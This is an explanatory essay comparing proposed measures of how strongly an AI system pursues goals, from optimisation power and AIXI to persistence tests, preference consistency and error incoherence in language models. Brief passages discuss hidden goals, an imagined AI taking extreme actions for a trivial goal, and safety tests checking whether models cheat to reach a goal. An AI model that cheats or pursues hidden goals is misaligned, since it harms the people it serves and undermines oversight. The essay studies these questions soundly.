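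A measure that distinguishes these two systems should keep rising as a system pursues its goal more strongly. It should also separate pursuit from ability and detect goals that the tester did not name. Suppose four people are asked to find a lost ring in a large house. Anna gives up after an hour and Ben after a week, so Ben should score higher. Carla finds the ring in a minute with a metal detector, but her speed is weak evidence of how much she wanted it. David reads the owner's letters instead. A tester who measures only the search for the ring will think David is aimless, although he may be the most determined of the four.

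### Optimisation power

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes measuring how small a target a system hits. The tester ranks all possible outcomes by how well they serve the goal and counts those at least as good as the one the system achieved:

optimisation power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good / all possible outcomes)

The result is in bits, and each extra bit means a target half the size. Suppose a puzzle has 2²⁰ possible outcomes, about a million. A system that achieves the 32nd best has hit a target of 32 outcomes, or 2⁵, which gives

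−log₂(2⁵ / 2²⁰) = 15 bits

The best outcome scores 20 bits, and outcomes picked at random average about 1.4 bits. The formula does not include human performance, so it works the same way above and below human level.

However, the number of outcomes sets a new maximum score, which is 20 bits for this puzzle. If the tester adds another 2²⁰ outcomes, all worse than the existing ones, the system's score rises from 15 to 16 and the maximum rises to 21, even though the system has done nothing different.

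Some goals have a very low maximum score. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagines an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin does not land heads the next time someone flips it. The AI vaporises the coin, then builds a shell around a star to power an endless search for evidence that the coin still exists. It scores about 1 bit, because about half of the possible outcomes satisfy the goal, and an AI that put the coin in a drawer and did nothing more would score the same.

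Repeating a task raises the score even if the system is no more capable and pursues the goal no more strongly. Another commenter gives the example of a machine that solves a puzzle with eight possible states. It scores 3 bits for solving the puzzle once and 6 for solving it twice. Dividing by the number of attempts fixes this but also restores the 3-bit maximum.

### Small targets can be easy to hit

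The number of bits is a poor guide to difficulty. One commenter compares two tasks that both require ten million binary digits. In one, all the digits must be the same. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings qualify, so a correct answer earns 9,999,999 bits, but a one-line program can produce it. In the other, the digits must form a music file that people enjoy. Many more strings qualify, so success earns fewer bits, but writing a good song is much harder.

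Yudkowsky replied that the string of identical digits would be harder to find for someone who guessed at random and heard only "yes" or "no". It seems easy to people because they immediately see a short program for it. This is a reasonable defence of the formula as a description of outcomes, but it also means testers can't treat the number as a measure of effort or skill.

The number also depends on the system's resources. Someone who knows the password to a forgotten bank account with billions in it can bring about outcomes that Einstein couldn't, without being cleverer or more determined. In the lost ring example, Carla would score the same number of bits for finding the ring with her metal detector as anyone else would for finding it after a week of searching.

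### What would have happened anyway?

Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system does nothing:

optimisation power = −log₂(probability of doing at least this well by default)

Suppose a tester divides the inside of a bowl into 1,024 equal patches and finds a ball resting on the lowest one. Counting patches gives 10 bits. But a ball rolls to the bottom by itself, so the default probability is close to 1 and the new formula gives almost 0, which is more sensible.

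The score, however, depends heavily on the default. If a person in a city has a one in eight chance of ending up with a taco without trying, getting one scores 3 bits. In a desert, where the chance might be one in a million, it scores about 20. A commenter on the post uses a similar comparison to argue that choosing the right default is almost the whole problem, because the default already has to reflect what makes one outcome harder to reach than another. The commenter also imagines two buttons that are equally easy to press, one that makes the whole world ideal and one that delivers a taco. Pressing them takes the same effort but gives very different scores.

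For an AI agent, the default could be what happens when it is switched off, or what an earlier model or a competent person would have done. Using a competent person as the default brings back a human reference point, though the scale would continue above it.

Both formulas use only the order of the outcomes. The second best of three equally likely outcomes scores 0.58 bits, whether it is almost as good as the best or hardly better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers also using how much better each outcome is than the worst, but then adding a terrible outcome that can never happen changes the scores.

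### Charging for the description of a goal

As with the maximum entropy measure, a tester who may assume any goal can always invent one that fits. If 30 coin flips give a random-looking sequence, the tester could claim that someone wanted exactly that sequence and used 30 bits of optimisation power to get it. Yudkowsky's answer is to accept a goal only if describing it, and how powerfully the system pursues it, makes the whole description of events shorter. Writing down the desired sequence takes 30 bits, so assuming this goal doesn't shorten the description.

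A large number of bits doesn't prove that something was pursuing a goal. Suppose the only system that could have interfered would have achieved at least 100 bits. An outcome worth 10 bits is then evidence that the system didn't interfere, even though chance would produce an outcome that good only once in 1,024 tries.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), the mathematician and AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy builds the charge for the goal into a measure of agency:

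agency = *L*(performance) − *L*(goal and beliefs)

*L*(performance) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that achieves the goal at least as well as the system does. *L*(goal and beliefs) is the length of the shortest description of the goal together with the system's initial beliefs about the world. The measure uses whichever goal and beliefs make the difference between these two lengths largest, so the tester doesn't have to name a goal.

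Suppose describing the aim of winning at Go and the beliefs that go with it takes 3,000 bits, and the shortest program that plays as well as a certain system takes 50,000 bits. The system then scores at least 47,000. The invented goal "make exactly the moves this system makes" also fits perfectly, but describing it takes about as many bits as the program, so that goal gives a score close to 0.

Kosoy notes that this scale has no upper limit. But a program's score can't be much higher than its length, because the program itself is one way to achieve the goal that well. A commenter points out that very strong optimisers can be short. A chess program that examines every possible continuation might fit into a few thousand bits and would play perfectly on an impossibly fast computer. It would score a few thousand bits at most, while a worse player with a longer program could score more.

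Kosoy agrees, and regards this version as a toy model that should eventually account for computing time. Her related definition of goal-directed intelligence can include a penalty for a program's time and memory use as well as its length. The penalty uses the logarithm of the time, so searching through every string of *n* bits adds about as much to it as storing *n* bits in the program.

Neither version separates how hard a system pursues a goal from how capable it is. A beginner who thinks as hard as possible about every chess move will still score low if a short program can play equally well. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job, so nobody can calculate the score exactly.

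Even an infinite score might not identify the goal. Kosoy originally conjectured that if the same behaviour is ideal for two goals, the goals must be nearly equivalent. She later accepted that this is false as stated, since two goals can give different values to the results of an action the system never takes and still have the same ideal behaviour. For example, if a Go program never plays a certain bad move, its games can't show how low a value its goal gives the position after that move.

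### Recovery from disturbance

In his 2020 essay *The Ground of Optimization*, Alex Flint defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting states, despite disturbances along the way. His definition does not start from a ranking of outcomes.

Testers can measure goal-directedness without knowing the goal by disturbing the system in different ways and seeing where it ends up. If a room always returns to 20 degrees after someone opens a window, 20 degrees is probably the target. Testers can then open two windows, or remove the door, and record the largest disturbance from which the room recovers. This scale has no fixed maximum as long as the testers can think of larger disturbances.

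But a more powerful heater will also recover from larger disturbances, so the result depends on ability as well as goal pursuit. A ball in a bowl would also count as goal-directed, since it rolls back to the bottom after a push. Capable systems are also harder to test because they may recover by an unfamiliar route. If a delivery agent loses its van and sends the parcel by train, almost everything about the situation changes except where the parcel ends up, and the testers have to recognize that the destination is what matters.

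### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that averages a system's success over every environment a computer could simulate. In each environment the system receives rewards, scaled so that the total is at most 1:

universal intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−*K*) × expected reward

*K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so an environment that takes one more bit to describe counts half as much. Suppose there were only three environments, with lengths of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A system that earns 0.8, 0.4 and 0 in them scores

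0.8/4 + 0.4/8 + 0/32 = 0.25

and one that earned the full reward in all three would score 0.41.

The ideal agent for this measure is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI gives the weight above to every environment that fits its observations so far, then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No system can beat its score, because AIXI is defined to maximise this average. It doesn't earn the full reward in every environment, since it has to learn which one it is in.

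Strong systems would be hard to tell apart on this scale. Mastering an environment that takes 40 bits to describe adds less than a trillionth of a point, however difficult the environment is.

Nobody can calculate the score, because that requires finding the shortest program that simulates an environment. Proving that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can determine whether a program that is still running will ever finish. AIXI is impossible to compute for the same reason.

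The score also depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal Turing machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Suppose a maze takes 5 bits to describe and a card game takes 25 in one language, and the lengths are swapped in another. A system that masters only the maze gets 1/32 from it in the first language and about one 33-millionth in the second. These scores are reversed for a system that masters only the card game, so the choice of language determines which system is rated more intelligent.

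Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of machine. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter constructed machines for which AIXI initially assigns a high probability that any departure from some fixed behaviour will end its reward permanently. AIXI therefore never departs from that behaviour and never gets the evidence that would correct its estimate. On such a machine, a program that always does the same thing can score almost as high as AIXI. Kosoy's measure is less sensitive to the choice of machine, because changing the machine only adds or subtracts a limited number of bits, whereas in the measure Hibbard examined those bits are in an exponent.

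José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a practical version in 2010. Their test uses a sample of environments and a measure of complexity that is computable because it includes running time. Random behaviour scores zero on average. The environments become more complex as the system succeeds. Testers can stop at any time and still get an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. In a small early trial, however, people and a simple trial-and-error learning program got similar scores. If that result is typical, the test's environments leave out much of what makes people more capable than such a program.

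### Systems that want something else

Universal intelligence counts only the reward the tester has chosen. *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* compares this to calling a paperclip-making machine stupid because it produces few staples. The post suggests measuring how well a system achieves convergent instrumental goals, which help with almost any final goal. Obtaining energy is one example. A paperclip maker and a staple maker would both build power plants, so a tester could recognise that each is pursuing a goal before knowing which goal it is.

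The amount of energy a system can obtain has no obvious upper limit, but obtaining it takes ability as well as determination. The measure would also underrate agents whose goals need few resources. The post mentions an agent that wants to die as quickly as possible, and an impatient one that takes a small gain now instead of building up its means first. Both could be fully devoted to their goals and still score very low.

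### How much will a system give up?

Psychologists measure motivation more directly, by requiring more and more effort for the same reward. In a progressive-ratio task, a person might have to press a button 10 times for the first coin, 20 for the second and 40 for the third. The number of presses at which the person gives up indicates how much they want another coin. This scale has no fixed top, because the experimenter can always require more presses.

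Another test measures persistence by how long people keep trying to make words out of sets of letters, some of which have no solution. This may not fully separate pursuit from ability. Skill can't help anyone solve an impossible anagram, but a very skilled person may quickly see that no word exists and stop. A tester who counts only the minutes would wrongly rate this person as less persistent than someone who didn't notice.

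Everitt and colleagues tried two tests of persistence on language models. In the falling-tower test, they asked each model to build a 15-block tower, which collapsed when it reached a certain height. The model could then rebuild it or give up. Ranking the models by the average height they achieved gave roughly the same order as ranking them by their main goal-directedness scores, except for the Gemini models.

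The other test counted how many readings a model took when it only had to estimate the height of one block. Each additional reading improved the estimate less than the one before. Ranking the models by their median number of readings again gave roughly the same order, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. This is some evidence that the tests measure the same trait, but it comes from only eight models.

The number of readings can be misleading because language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output. The researchers used the median because a few runs with endless readings can greatly raise an average. They also excluded runs that didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100. This sensibly removes broken runs, but it would also exclude a system that deliberately took 500 readings.

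A price for each reading would make the result easier to interpret. Let *c* be the price, *σ* the standard deviation of a reading, *n* the number of readings, and *w* how much the system cares about the squared error of its estimate. Its total loss is

*w* × *σ*²/*n* + *c* × *n*

The loss is smallest when *n* = *σ*√(*w*/*c*), so a tester who sees where the system stops can work out

*w* = *c* × *n*²/*σ*²

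A system that stops after 20 readings acts as if accuracy mattered four times as much to it as to one that stops after 10. There is no upper limit on *w*. The formula also accounts for one kind of ability, which is how much precision a system can extract from each reading. A system that extracts twice as much has half the *σ* and needs only half as many readings for the same *w*. Someone who only counted readings would wrongly conclude that it gave accuracy less weight.

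This method works only if the system understands what it must give up for accuracy and chooses sensibly. It measures how strongly the system favors accuracy relative to what it gives up, so the result may change if the system has to give up something else. The tester also still has to name the goal.

A very high goal-directedness score may be undesirable. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles require agents to be only partly devoted to a goal. For example, it's good to make money, but not by fraud. A safety test could therefore set a goal that a system can reach only by cheating, and check whether the system cheats when the goal becomes more valuable.

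### Consistent choices

Economists can look for goals in people's choices without asking what they want. Suppose a shopper has $10 a day to spend on apples and pears:

| Day | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | The shopper buys | Cost that day of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples and 4 pears | $8 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 apples and 2 pears | $8 |

On each day, the shopper could have bought the other day's basket and had $2 left over. If the shopper always prefers more fruit, no fixed set of preferences explains both choices. A common score for such data is the largest share of the budget at which the contradictions disappear. Here it is 0.8, because with less than $8 the shopper couldn't have afforded the other basket. Perfectly consistent choices score 1.

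Yiting Chen and colleagues used this method on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. The model made 25 budget decisions in each of four areas: risk, spending now or later, sharing with another person, and food. Its average consistency score was above 0.99 in all four, while 347 people averaged between about 0.96 and 0.99. The model's scores fell when the researchers described the prices in an unusual way, so its consistency depended partly on the wording.

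A model from 2023 already scored close to the maximum, so later models can't score much higher. A score of 1 also doesn't require strong pursuit of anything, since a program that always spends its whole budget on apples is perfectly consistent.

*Utility Engineering*, by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, extended the idea in 2025 to choices between states of the world. The researchers showed language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred. They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. A single scale of values also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

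This method can reveal preferences that the testers didn't expect, as long as the relevant outcomes are on their list. But the models only answered questions, so the results don't show whether they would act on those preferences in a task. A model may consistently choose a tall tower over a short one in its answers and still measure each block only once when building a tower.

### Consistent mistakes

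When a system fails, the pattern of its errors may show whether it was pursuing a different goal. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a 2026 paper by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, divides errors into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the correct answer is 10. A system that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A second system answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half, so its average is correct, its variance is 9, and its incoherence is 1. Both have an average squared error of 9, but only the first system's errors are what one would expect if it steadily pursued the wrong goal.

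In all the tasks and leading models the researchers tested, models were more incoherent the longer they spent reasoning or acting. The effect of model size varied, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. These results are evidence against assuming that as systems get stronger, their remaining failures will increasingly look like the pursuit of a hidden goal.

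Higher incoherence doesn't necessarily mean less reliable behaviour. If a new model has a squared bias of 1 instead of 9 and a variance of 4 instead of 9, its incoherence rises from 50% to 80% even though both kinds of error have fallen. A system that makes no errors has no incoherence score, because the formula divides zero by zero.

An error in the answer key can also make a system look consistently biased, so a tester might suspect a hidden goal when the system is right.

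### How the proposals compare

None of these measures meets all three requirements. How much a system will give up for a goal comes closest to measuring how strongly it pursues that goal, if testers can correct for the system's ability. But testers have to know which goal to test, and the measures that search for unknown goals are either impossible to compute or limited to outcomes that someone thought to include.

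| Measure | Keeps rising with stronger pursuit | Separates pursuit from ability | Detects goals the tester did not name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation power | Only until the system reaches the best outcome | No | Only with a charge for describing the goal |
| Kosoy's agency measure | Has no finite top, but rises with ability | No | In principle, but nobody can compute it |
| Recovery from disturbance | While testers can find larger disturbances | No | Yes, if testers recognise the target |
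| Universal intelligence | No, AIXI has the highest possible score | No | No |
| Pursuit of instrumental goals | Only for goals that benefit from more resources | No | Detects pursuit, but not the final goal |
| Price paid for a goal | Yes | Partly, with a correction for ability | No |
| Consistency of choices | No, it stops at perfect consistency | Partly, since a weak system can be consistent | Only among the outcomes on offer |
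| Incoherence of errors | No, it runs only from 0 to 1 | Partly, since it ignores the total size of the errors | Steady errors can suggest one |
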